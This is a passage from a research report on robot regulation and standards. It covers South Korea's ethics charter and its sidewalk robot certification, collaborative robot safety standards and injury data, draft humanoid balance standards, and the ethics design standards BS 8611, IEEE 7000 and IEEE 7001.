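Later in 2008 the ministry held the country's first workshop on robot ethics, in Seoul. According to 주, the participants agreed that research on robot ethics would help the industry last and that the government should balance technology with ethics. But they thought experts and the public first had to settle some large questions, including whether a robot is a machine or a new species, whether it can have morals, how the charter would relate to other human norms, and how it could reflect the views of different religions, cultures and classes. The outcome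 was a decision to enact the charter in the medium to long term, following the five-year plan.

Most of these questions came from chapters 2 and 4. Neither a duty to recycle robots nor a ban on illegal modification depends on whether a robot is a new species. The ministry could have dropped the two chapters about robots' own conduct and enacted the rest, which would also have fitted the Act's definition. Instead, it waited for society to agree on the nature of robots, which delayed the charter indefinitely.

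The charter was still a draft in 2011, when 주 urged the government to enact a charter quickly so that South Korea could lead the international discussion. But 주 also wanted it to be open to robots having a right to life, owning property and being punished for crimes, which would have made agreement even harder.

A search of Korean and English sources found no charter promulgated between 2012 and December 2026, and no later official draft. The search could have missed an obscure notice, but the law requires the government to publicize the charter once it exists, so a charter that nobody can find would mean the government had not done so.

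Article 18 is still in force. It appears in the table of contents of the Act as amended in October 2025 (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). The implementing decree still has one article on the charter's content and another on the composition of a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024). The legislature has amended the Act 21 times and deleted the chapter on investment companies, but it has not removed the charter clause or changed its "may" to "shall".

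The removal of quality certification matters more for the comparison. The original Act provided for a body designated by the minister to certify the quality of robot products. According to the old clause as 주 quotes it, the certification was meant to ensure quality and help robots spread, and it was not a condition of sale. In 2016 the legislature rewrote that article so that the minister "may establish policies" on quality, and deleted the seven articles after it. The law therefore lost a technical instrument after eight years but kept the charter clause, which was unused.

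### From exemptions to a certificate

Delivery robots created a different pressure because they could not legally use pavements. Each company needed an exemption through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends certain rules for a trial. The robot maker ROBOTIS received the industry's first exemption from the Road Traffic Act in 2019 (Kim, 2024, *ROBOTIS, first in Korea to obtain safety certification for outdoor mobile robots*). Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service* (2022) lists the transport ministry as responsible for the company Mobin's permit, with the interior ministry, the police and the data protection authority also involved. Mobin received approval in August 2022 and started work almost seven months later.

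That same August, members of both main parties introduced bills to end this arrangement. ETNews' *Proposed amendments to Road Traffic Act and Intelligent Robot Act* reported that Jeong Il-young of the Democratic Party wanted to amend the Road Traffic Act so that delivery robots could use pavements. Yang Geum-hee of the People Power Party proposed a matching amendment to the robot law to introduce a safety certificate, as Kim described in *"Autonomous Driving Robot with Safety Approved for Sidewalk Passage" Bill Proposed*. South Korea promulgated the robot amendment on 16 May 2023, and it took effect on 17 November.

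South Korea also notified the World Trade Organization of the draft tests, as TBT WTO Indonesia's *Public Notice on Enactment Proposal for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification* records. Governments do this for technical rules that could keep foreign products out.

A robot that passes certification counts as a pedestrian, so it may use the pavement but may not jaywalk or cross on a red light. Shin and Jeong's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks* gives the limits for eligible robots as 500 kg and 15 km/h. Operators must carry insurance, and the ministry asked the robot industry's association to help get affordable policies onto the market within weeks. Charters had treated the question of who pays when a robot injures someone as a matter of principle. The insurance requirement deals with it without settling whether the designer, the operator or the software was at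 fault.

The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA) examines the robots. Asia Economy's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* reports 16 test items, including speed control, emergency stop, obstacle detection, road crossing, staying within the operating zone, and control devices. As its name suggests, KIRIA's task is to promote the industry whose products it examines. But the Act provides for revoking certificates and has a chapter on penalties.

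A ministry notice sets out the detailed criteria, so the ministry can change a test without going back to the legislature. The notice, listed in TÜV Rheinland's *Notification of "Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification"*, is numbered 2025-021, which suggests that it is a later version than the one the first robots passed.

KIRIA awarded the first certificates in January 2024, to ROBOTIS's GAEMI and to a delivery robot from Newbility. Newbility had been running robots at 15 sites under exemptions and could now use pavements anywhere in the country. Its robots also filmed passers-by, and it needed a separate exemption to use the original video to improve its software. The science ministry's sandbox committee had granted that exemption eight days before the certificates, on condition that the company protect personal data. Chapter 5 of the draft charter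 had given makers a duty to protect information, but in practice the duty came from data protection law and had little to do with the charter or the certificate.

### The MobED Pro at the kerb

Hyundai's MobED Pro is a low wheeled platform that can carry goods or cameras and steers itself with laser scanners and cameras. It received its certificate on 22 June 2026, according to Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets*. A month later 현 (2026), in *배민, 새 로봇 인증 취득해 다음달 출격…자율주행 배달 성능도 UP*, reported a certificate for the Dilly X3-R 1.4, a robot from the company behind the delivery app Baemin. The registered values are similar, apart from one line:

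| | MobED Pro | Dilly X3-R 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 750 mm | 612.5 mm |
| Maximum weight | 132.5 kg | 99.8 kg |
| Maximum payload | 49 kg | 20 kg |
| Top speed | 10 km/h | 9 km/h |
| Steepest slope | 10° | 10° |
| Top speed on slopes | 5.86 km/h | 5.86 km/h |
| Pedestrian crossings | Not allowed | Allowed |

A KIRIA official told Shin that Hyundai had applied without the crossing test, so KIRIA barred the robot from crossings. The certificate also lists only short-range wireless remote control, so the MobED Pro has to stay within sight of its operator. Together, these restrictions rule out most city deliveries. Shin expects the robot to start in factories, parks, campuses and resorts, where it can be useful without crossing roads. Baemin's robot passed the crossing test, and the company planned to start using it in August.

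This is the clearest case so far of a document shaping how people use a robot. A MobED Pro waits at the kerb because Hyundai left out the crossing test. The restriction is also proportionate, because KIRIA could approve the robot for some uses without approving it for all. That flexibility may be new. In 2024 Asia Economy reported that a robot had to meet all 16 criteria, including crossing, so either the ministry had since changed the rules or crossing had always been optional for robots that stay off the road.

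The speeds work in a similar way. On flat ground at 10 km/h, a MobED Pro at its maximum weight has a kinetic energy of about 510 joules, nearly seven times that of the home robot in ISO's worked example. At 5.86 km/h it has about 176 joules. Two robots with different weights and top speeds are unlikely to produce the same result to two decimal places, so the 5.86 km/h on the certificate probably comes from the test procedure, not from KIRIA driving the robot down a ramp and measuring a safe speed. If so, it is weak evidence of how well either machine brakes on a hill.

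Hyundai and Kia delivered their first production MobED to South Korea's radioactive waste agency on 30 November 2026, ZDNet Korea reported. The agency will use the robot for safety inspections at a waste facility. Pedestrian rights probably make little difference on a closed site like that.

Legged robots are harder to certify. As 방 (2026) explains in *마음AI, 4족보행 로봇 보행자도로 순찰 규제특례 심의*, the tests are designed for wheeled robots, while a four-legged robot constantly changes its posture and its points of contact with the ground. It can topple, slip or kick someone in mid-step. The company Maum AI wants six four-legged robots to patrol riverside paths and parks in the city of Cheonan, where they would warn people of rising water and look for anyone who has collapsed. In October 2026 a committee was considering the company's request for an exemption, which wheeled robots had also needed before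 2023.

A search found no official total of certified robots. News reports and company announcements name at least five models from four companies: GAEMI, Newbility's robot, Baemin's Dilly X3 (June 2025) and X3-R 1.4, and the MobED Pro. The true number is probably higher, since smaller companies attract less coverage. A count of models would also be a poor measure of how widely the robots are used, because one certificate can cover a single prototype or a fleet of hundreds.

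### Sixteen years apart

The draft charter dates from 2007 and the certificate from 2023, so the two did not compete directly within the law. Nobody was losing money in 2007 because South Korea had no robot ethics charter. By 2023, however, 14 companies were running outdoor robots under exemptions and had a product, trial data and a strong reason to want a permanent rule. A government brochure on smart cities also presents delivery robots as an answer to a shortage of riders, 47% of whom had been in a traffic accident.

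The certificate's power also comes from the Road Traffic Act. Robots could not use the pavement, and the legislature made the certificate the way to get permission. If it had instead granted pedestrian status to every robot whose maker signed the ethics charter, makers would have signed within days, and the charter would have determined which robots could use the pavement. That would have been a poor way to keep people safe, since signing a charter doesn't test a robot's brakes. But the charter would have controlled use, which is one of the signs of influence set out at the start. By contrast, the quality certification that the legislature dropped in 2016 included technical tests, but no permission depended on it.

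Comparing the 2006 safety standards with the 2007 charter removes much of the problem of timing, since both came from the same ministry within about a year. Neither was binding. The committees finished their standards and kept adding to them, while the charter stalled on the question of what a robot is. This suggests that technical standards have an advantage, because people who disagree about whether machines can have morals can still agree on the width of a gap. But the British group finished its five rules within about a year by treating robots as products, and South Korea later adopted ethics principles for AI and an AI law. The 2007 draft therefore seems to have failed more because of what it tried to settle than because it was a charter. There is no evidence that either the standards or the draft changed a robot at the time.

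The certificate changed where robots go. Newbility delivers food in parts of Seoul and Incheon, GAEMI collects recycling and patrols a park in Seoul, and in August 2026 a Newbility robot started patrolling the grounds of Deoksu Palace, according to iNews24. Some of this would have happened under exemptions, but more slowly and in fewer places. Neither the companies' announcements nor the news reports include injury figures for certified robots or for the earlier ones that ran under exemptions, so we can't tell whether the 16 tests also made the robots safer.

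## 2008 to 2026: collaborative robots in use, and whether standards caused the change

Collaborative robots have a much longer record than South Korea's certified delivery robots. Factories have used collaborative robots for about 18 years, trade associations count them, and researchers have studied deaths and injuries around industrial robots for even longer.

### Which came first

| Year | Standards | Robots |
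|---|---|---|
| 2006 | ISO lets people work next to a running arm, within simple limits | |
| About 2008 | | Universal Robots, a Danish company, starts selling collaborative arms |
| 2011 | ISO drops the fixed limits and adds a part for integrators | |
| 2012 | The American robot standard comes into line with ISO's | |
| 2016 | ISO publishes contact limits for each region of the body | |
| 2023 | | Collaborative robots reach 10.5% of installations worldwide |
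| 2025 | ISO moves the contact limits into the main standard | Nearly 20% of robot orders in North America |

The 2016 limits can't have created the product, which was already about eight years old. They could only have affected how many factories bought such arms and how those factories ran them. The 2006 edition is a better candidate because it came first and contained figures engineers could design for, such as a static force of 150 newtons. But a committee has little reason to set conditions for working beside a running arm unless some of its members expect somebody to build an arm for that use. The 2006 edition probably recorded a change already under way and also made it easier for the first companies to sell their arms.

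### How a standard could reach a factory

The engineer who designs a robot arm is the first person who might act on a safety standard. An arm can detect a collision with a single torque sensor in each joint, but if that sensor sticks at its last reading, nobody finds out until the arm hits someone and keeps pushing. Because of the 2011 edition's rule on single faults, makers generally needed a second channel. An inspector who opens the arm can find that channel, but a customer watching a demonstration can't tell whether it is there. Customer demand alone is therefore unlikely to explain why makers added it, although a careful company worried about lawsuits might have done so without the rule.

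Certifying such functions also saves work. Once the maker has proved that the arm's force limit is reliable, buyers don't have to test the electronics themselves. They still have to assess the gripper, the workpiece and the table.

The best evidence that the limits created something new is the spring-loaded gauge that technicians use to measure a robot's impact. It has very little use except to compare a collision with the limit for a body part. The limits also let buyers put a number in a contract and refuse a cell that clamps the gauge with 170 newtons when the limit is 140. The 2011 edition had no such number, so the buyer and the integrator could only have argued about whether the risk assessment was reasonable.

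Insurers and inspectors can also make demands. Germany's accident insurers pay for workplace injuries, and their research institute recommended limits on contact force in 2009, seven years before ISO did. A German integrator could have started measuring contact forces without any ISO document. The insurers deserve some of the credit for whatever the limits achieved.

EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots* reports that in the United States, OSHA revised the robot chapter of its technical manual with the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade association that developed the American robot standard. Inspectors work from that manual, so they could learn the industry's approach to safety from it without that approach becoming law.

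### Sales

Collaborative robots made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, or about 57,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in a summary of its position paper, *How robots work alongside humans*. For 2024, Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026), a vendor's report that credits IFR, gives a share of nearly 12%, or about 65,000. IFR's announcement *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use, but it does not give a share for collaborative robots.

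Most of the growth in robot installations between 2014 and 2023 came from conventional robots. Factories in Asia, Europe and the Americas installed about 213,000 robots in 2014, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). By 2023 the yearly total had risen by roughly 330,000. Even if nobody had bought a collaborative robot in 2014, collaborative robots would account for only about a sixth of that increase. The rest did not depend on any rule about working without a fence.

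A3 counts orders in North America, where collaborative robots' share is higher but unstable. They made up 28.6% of orders in the last quarter of 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026), and 12.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Robot Report. Because the share can more than halve in two quarters, it is a poor measure of a standard's slow effect.

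The reporting of the A3 figures shows that ISO's wording had some influence on vocabulary. The Robot Report calls these machines "force- and power-limited robot arms", which is nearly ISO's name for the fourth method of collaboration.

Price and ease of use may also explain the sales. In the first half of 2026, companies ordered 2,774 collaborative robots for $114 million, or about $41,000 each. The other robots they ordered cost an average of about $69,000. Collaborative arms are lighter and carry less, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but a small company may care more about the price than about working next to the arm. IFR adds that collaborative robots are easy to program, sometimes by moving the arm by hand, and easy to relocate. This suits companies that make small batches and don't have automation engineers.

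IFR also says that factories use collaborative robots in many setups "where a direct human-robot interaction is not required", so sales of these robots are weak evidence that factories removed fences.

More worryingly, IFR tells potential buyers that such robots "most often require no additional safety measures". Under ISO's rules, whether a robot needs them depends on the application, and a buyer can't know before doing the risk assessment. IFR represents the industry that sells the arms, and a small company that trusts its claim could easily skip the risk assessment, on which the whole standard depends.

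### The price of going without a fence

Contact limits make a robot slower. Under the 2016 limits, the 12 kg effective-mass arm in the earlier worked example could hit a person's chest at up to 0.58 m/s, or a trapped hand at about 0.15 m/s. The estimate below of the effect on output assumes that the arm carries parts 0.8 m from a tray to a fixture and returns for the next one. It allows 2 seconds per cycle for gripping and releasing, ignores acceleration, and slows the arm to 0.15 m/s only for the last 10 cm before the fixture.

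| Arrangement | Speed over most of the path | Time per part |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a fence | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 s |
| No fence, 2016 chest limit | 0.58 m/s | 5.3 s |
| No fence, chest limit from Fraunhofer's measurements | 0.23 m/s | 9.2 s |

The fenced robot makes about 70% more parts than the second arrangement and three times as many as the third. If a worker only has to refill the tray every half hour, the factory would do better to keep the fence or use a scanner that slows the arm when someone approaches. IFR similarly considers ordinary robots with laser scanners, locking gates or safety mats a good solution where people have to step in from time to time, because the robots keep their speed and payload.

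Verification adds to the cost. The integrator needs a force gauge and someone who can use it, and has to repeat the measurements when the workpiece changes. A company that changes products every week, the sort of customer IFR has in mind for collaborative robots, would have to measure most often. It could avoid this by running the arm very slowly or putting up a fence.

Sales figures can't show how many companies have done so, because they don't record whether an arm is fenced. Researchers could find out by surveying a representative sample of integrators about how many of their collaborative arms run unfenced, at what speed, and whether the standard helped. The complaints on record come from a few developers and researchers, and they conflict. Panasonic's engineers found the care robot standard hard to use partly because it had no numbers, while Han and colleagues found the numbers for factory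 robots too strict.

### Deaths

Layne (2023), in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national register of fatal work injuries for keywords and found 41 deaths in 26 years. This is a count, with no rate per robot or per worker.

Deaths are also too rare to reveal the effect of a standard. At 1.6 a year, there would be about eight deaths in five years, and about four in the next five if a new standard halved the risk. But if the risk had not changed and 12 deaths fell at random across the ten years, at least eight would fall in the first half about one time in five. A researcher who saw deaths drop from eight to four couldn't rule out chance, even though the standard in this example had saved four lives.

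### Injuries

Injuries are more common. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) went through the severe injury reports that employers file with OSHA and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, mainly causing finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

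The rate of severe accidents can be roughly estimated. The Americas had about 542,000 industrial robots in use in 2024, and the United States accounted for 68% of that year's installations there, according to Müller. If the United States also had 68% of the robots in use, it had about 370,000. That implies roughly two severe accidents a year involving stationary robots for every 100,000 robots. The true rate was probably higher, because fewer robots were in use during most of the years the accident data cover. No matching figure exists from before the 2011 standard, so even a precise estimate would not show whether the rate changed.

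The largest study is *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the state insurer's records for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "manipulator". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matching claims and kept 1,076. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims for injuries that kept someone off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. The researchers note that robot standards appeared in 2006, 2011, 2012 and 2016, and suggest that the decline is "perhaps" evidence that the standards worked.

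This is the most direct claim that standards reduced injuries, but the data show only that it may be true. Suresh and colleagues had no reliable count of employees, so they could not calculate injury rates. If Ohio's factories had more robots in 2020 than in 2001, the risk per robot fell by more than half. But if they had fewer workers, some of the decline reflects fewer people near the machines. The study ends in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for part of the year. Very large employers tend to insure themselves, so their injuries are mostly missing from the data.

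The study also has no comparison group. If claims involving presses and conveyors fell just as fast, the cause was probably something that affected all machinery, such as better training or stricter supervision. The researchers estimated a trend over the whole period but did not test for a break after any particular standard. A break would be hard to find because a new standard mainly affects new installations, and older robots may keep running for years.

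Many of the injuries did not involve the hazards that contact limits address. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, and another tenth from falls, slips and trips. The robot had no power in 202 claims. Something struck the worker or caught part of the body in 445 claims, or 41%. Contact limits could have affected at most about that many, and probably far fewer.

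Suresh and colleagues report that three quarters of the claims involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications". This figure mostly shows that people got hurt while working with robots, and it is not an injury rate for collaborative robots. The reviewers worked from one to three sentences about each accident, did not know the robot's model, and counted tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. The claims start in 2001, years before Universal Robots sold an arm, and 150 of them involved a robot in a cage.

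Temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 of the injury claims, and 98 of those involved people working in manufacturing. An agency worker may arrive at a robot cell with little training and leave before learning how the robot behaves.

### What the injury data cannot separate

Robots can reduce injuries whatever standard they follow, because they take over dangerous work. ACSH's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* summarises an American study of workplaces in hazardous industries. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 12 fewer injuries per 1,000 full-time workers, though there was no effect on more severe injuries. Injuries could therefore fall in a country that installed many robots after 2011, even if the standard had no effect.

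None of these studies isolates the effect of a safety standard on injuries. The search for this report was limited, so such a study may exist, but the way robot injuries are recorded makes that unlikely. Claims Journal (2019) quoted the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) on the lack of standard codes for these injuries. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes how investigators in Washington state searched injury records for keywords to find cases. None of the three American studies has a separate category for collaborative robots.

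Better records would not be expensive. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. If the reports also gave the installation date and the method of collaboration, researchers could compare arms installed just before and just after a new edition of a standard, in the same industry and year. They would still need to know how many arms from each group were in use. Until someone collects such data, the case that standards made factories safer rests on the features the standards required and on the assumption that those features work.

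### A robot that falls when it stops

ISO already had simple limits for working beside collaborative arms when they went on sale, but humanoid robots have reached factories without a safety standard of their own. The proposal for a new ISO standard, which the British trade association MTA circulated, says that legged and other balancing machines are already in use at facilities and that no existing standard fits them. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces.

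The main difficulty is the protective stop. An ordinary robot arm can stop, apply its brakes and lose power without much danger to anyone outside its reach. But a humanoid needs power to stay upright, so if its controller cuts the power because a person has come too close, the robot may fall on that person.

The energy involved is large. If a rigid body of height $L$ and mass $m$, with its weight spread evenly, topples over about its feet, the energy released and the speed of the top as it reaches the floor are:

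$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mgL \qquad v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

For a robot 1.7 m tall that weighs 70 kg, this gives about 580 joules and 7 m/s. ISO's example of a home robot has 75 joules of kinetic energy at full speed. A real humanoid would fold at the knees and hips and hit the floor less hard, but its head could still do serious harm.

A monitored stop, which keeps the motors powered and checks for movement, is also difficult. A balancing robot constantly makes small corrections, so the check would have to tolerate some movement, and someone would have to decide how much. The robot could instead crouch or sit down before the power goes off, but this takes time and requires working motors, sensors and balance software, any of which may be the reason for the stop. An emergency stop is harder still, because if a humanoid is crushing someone's arm, cutting the power may loosen its grip but also drop the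 robot on them.

Balance therefore becomes a safety function that needs a reliability target. At performance level d, the usual level for robot arms, a thousand humanoids each running 4,000 hours a year could have up to four dangerous failures a year in total. Engineers would have to show that the software constantly adjusting every leg joint is this reliable, which is much harder than showing it for a brake.

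A committee is now working on these problems through a new standard, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the ISO working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, although *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists a working draft by June 2025. According to DIN, work on a European version began in January 2026. That work could eventually lead to a harmonised standard.

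In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft, open for comments from committee members. It still had to go through a vote on the draft standard and, normally, another on the final text, so it is almost certainly unpublished in December 2026. On Novanta's timeline, it would be published in mid-2028. A second part, for companies that integrate these robots into workplaces, is to follow separately.

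The scope leaves large gaps. It excludes homes, for which ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls, although a remotely steered humanoid falls just as hard as an autonomous one.

Humanoids can be used legally in European factories despite the lack of a standard, because a maker can show in other ways that its robot meets the law. For now, the simplest way to protect people from a falling robot is to put up a fence that keeps them farther away than the robot's height.

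## 2016 to 2026: ethical concerns written into standards

### Harms without contact

Fences can protect people from a falling robot but not from harms that involve no physical contact. When the company behind Jibo, a small talking robot for the home, was about to switch off its servers, the robot told its owners that its time with them had been a pleasure. The owners knew that the message came from the developers, but recordings spread on social media. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots* that people who saw only a recording could easily misjudge what was going on inside the robot.

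Makers have a commercial reason to allow such misunderstandings. People who feel attached to a robot find it more usable and intend to keep using it. Attachment can be good for them too, since a walking aid helps only people who use it. But an attached user may become dependent on the robot, trust it with things it cannot do, or suffer when it breaks down or someone takes it away.

Care robots raise further problems of this kind. Their cameras film visitors as well as users. If a robot brings the meals, the neighbour who used to bring them may stop coming. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), caregivers, therapists and relatives discussed a robot that would guide people to the therapy room. They wanted it to make residents feel secure as well as avoid injuring them.

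### The case against ISO 13482

The 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, barely addresses these harms. The legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga has criticised it for this since 2015. Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019), in *Robots, standards and the law*, argue that it treats safety as mainly physical, although European law protects people's mental as well as their physical integrity. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Someone who wears a certified exoskeleton but is terrified of falling will move stiffly, which makes the machine work badly.

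ISO's own definition of harm would allow a broader approach. In *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction*, Martinetti, Chemweno and colleagues (2021) report that the general guide for writing safety standards used to define harm as "physical injury" or damage to health, and that a joint working group deleted the word "physical". The group gave two reasons that don't fit together very well: "injury" already meant physical damage, and the definition should allow for unreasonable psychological stress.

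Another complaint is that ISO 13482 does not clearly separate care robots from medical devices, because it relies on examples instead of defining "personal care". Cyberdyne sells its HAL suit in medical and non-medical versions, and according to Fosch Villaronga and Golia, companies sought the personal care certificate because its requirements were looser. They think the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices ended this practice, because a device with both a medical and a non-medical purpose must now meet both sets of requirements. That is arguable, since legislators wrote the rule with products such as coloured contact lenses in mind, and a company could reply that its two versions are separate devices with one purpose each.

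Some robots fit no category. *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of a feeding robot built from a robotic wheelchair and an industrial arm. Rules exist for the wheelchair and for the arm, but not for combining them to feed someone.

The last complaint is about who decides what the standards say. Companies have the technical knowledge and can pay people to attend meetings for years, which consumer groups and poorer countries often can't afford to do. Private committees therefore decide questions that affect the public, and sell the resulting standards. Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Robot Policy*, connect this to what the standards overlook, such as differences between women's and men's bodies.

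The committee was not entirely closed. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to ISO 13482, mentions consumer representatives among the standard's drafters. Legislatures can be one-sided too. Fosch Villaronga and Golia themselves report that the delivery robot company Starship helped Virginia write its law on delivery robots.

### Why a standard might stay narrow

Defenders of ISO 13482 can reply that it works because its scope is narrow. Two panels may disagree about a robot's effect on dignity in a way that two laboratories measuring its clamping force should not. If certification depended on both, a dispute about dignity could hold up a physically safe robot, much as South Korea's ethics charter stalled over how to define a robot. A committee of engineers also has no mandate to decide how much company a society owes its old people. ISO deliberately left out ethical issues, and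 BSI's guide says that further standards would cover them.

This answer works well for dignity and loneliness but poorly for users who get left out, because whether an exoskeleton is safe for a pregnant woman is a question about physical safety. Fosch Villaronga and Golia note that a robot can be certified even if its maker hasn't considered special requirements for such users. The narrow scope is also a problem for mental stress. European machinery law already requires makers to reduce it, and a standard that hardly covers the subject gives them little help in doing so.

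The division of labour works only if someone writes the other standards and somebody has a reason to follow them.

### BS 8611

BSI published the first of these, BS 8611, in April 2016. BS 8611 extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical harm, which it defines as damage a robot does to people's mental well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm, and the ethical risk depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The guide lists 20 hazards in four groups (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental), including deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment. For each hazard, it suggests ways to reduce the risk and to check that these measures work.

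According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade press article, designers should apply remedies in the usual order, starting with "inherently ethical design". They should make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, and as a general principle it should be no higher than when a person does the same job. The article lists six methods of checking: trials with users, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment, and compliance tests.

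Alan Winfield, who helped draft both the UK Principles of Robotics and BS 8611, later showed how such an assessment works. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) applies it to an imaginary teddy bear that talks, crawls and lets parents watch and listen through it. The table gives some of the results.

| Hazard | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | Explore a function that makes the bear "need to sleep" |
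| Child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| Child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce the child-minding mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Parents rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Nobody can find out what caused an accident | High | Store the last few hours of data inside the bear |

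The last response is the black box that EURON recommended in 2006. Winfield and Winkle specify how much to record and where to keep it, which EURON left to the engineer. The fourth response removes one of the product's five main functions. A general warning about over-reliance in a charter would be unlikely to lead to that change.

However, the first two responses conflict. A bear that says it needs to sleep is claiming to have a need, which the designers are trying to avoid in the second row. A plain time limit would reduce obsessive play without the pretence.

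### A care robot that becomes a friend

ISO's guide describes a household robot that fetches drinks and clears away cups. Suppose a company is adding speech to it, and one intended user is an 84-year-old widower who lives alone. The safety assessment covers injuries to his feet and fingers and burns from hot tea. Under BS 8611, the team also has to consider what the robot's speech might lead him to believe.

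The hazard is that he mistakes the robot for a friend. Suppose it greets him by name and says it missed him. He might confide in it without knowing who stores the recordings, put off his daughter's visits, and grieve when the company ends the service. He hears the greeting several times a day, so exposure is high. Severity varies, since most users would probably enjoy the greeting while a few might withdraw from other people. The team could reasonably rate the risk as medium, but another team could rate it high, and BS 8611 includes no measurement that would show which rating is right.

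He could also grow fond of a human carer and grieve when she left, so attachment alone does not make the robot worse. One difference is that a human carer who says she missed him may mean it.

The designers therefore start by removing every sentence in which the robot claims a feeling. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that a robot should say "I" only to give information, as in "I will bring you a glass of water". As a protective measure, the robot could suggest that he phone someone if nobody has visited for a week, but it would have to record who visits, so reducing one ethical risk would increase another. Last, the company informs him and his daughter what the robot cannot do and what will happen when the service ends. This may not help him at all if he has dementia, and BS 8611 warns that some users cannot understand instructions.

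Testers can check a robot's speech fairly easily by running thousands of conversations and searching them for claims of emotion. Checking what users believe requires a trial, and these trials are usually small. If one user in 20 became seriously dependent, a trial with 30 users would include no such case about one time in five.

He may still think of the robot as a friend, because people give names and personalities even to vacuum cleaners. The company has to decide how much of this is acceptable, as it does with the risk of a bruise. It can consult pain measurements for bruises, but Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust. They recommend bringing in psychologists and a varied group of users.

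BSI revised BS 8611 in March 2023, updating the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and verification. In its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI warned that the suggested measures "may not be sufficient for all scenarios". BS 8611 is still a guide. The 2016 edition rules out any claim of compliance, so a maker can't advertise compliance and a buyer can't easily demand it. By contrast, a British company that falsely claims to comply with ISO 13482 can be reported to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service.

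### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

With BS 8611, the team starts from a list of hazards. IEEE 7000 (2021), an engineering standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design, starts from the people a system will affect. It sets out five linked processes, which for the same robot would work roughly as follows:

1. **Explore the context.** The team describes how the robot will operate and whom it will affect: the widower, his daughter, paid carers, and visitors who get filmed.
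2. **Elicit and rank values.** The team asks these people about the robot's benefits and harms, its effect on their character and habits, and the duties it might breach. The answers might include honesty, privacy and staying in touch with family. The company then ranks them.
3. **Define ethical requirements.** Honesty becomes "the robot must not give users reason to think that it has feelings".
4. **Design according to risk.** The team works out what could defeat that requirement and writes system requirements that can be tested, such as "the speech system shall not produce first-person statements of emotion".
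5. **Manage transparency.** Throughout the project, the team records its decisions and tells the people affected what it has decided.

If an engineer wonders years later why the robot never says it is happy, they can trace the rule to a value and to the people who raised it. Ethics charters don't connect values to lines in a specification this way.

But IEEE 7000 prescribes a procedure without prescribing the outcome. Another company could follow all five steps, rank companionship above honesty, and build a robot that tells users it missed them. This approach avoids having a committee choose values for everyone, but it leaves the choice to the company that profits when users become attached to its robot.

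### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 (2021) is about a single value and is much easier to test against. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
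| 1 | Clear information on how the robot works, with examples of what it will do |
| 2 | Interactive material for learning and practising |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the robot has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs |

A tester can check level 3 by waiting until the robot enters the bedroom and asking it why it went in. Each group has its own scale, so a robot can be very transparent to accident investigators but quite opaque to the person it is helping. Designers can use the levels to specify a new robot, and assessors to grade an existing one.

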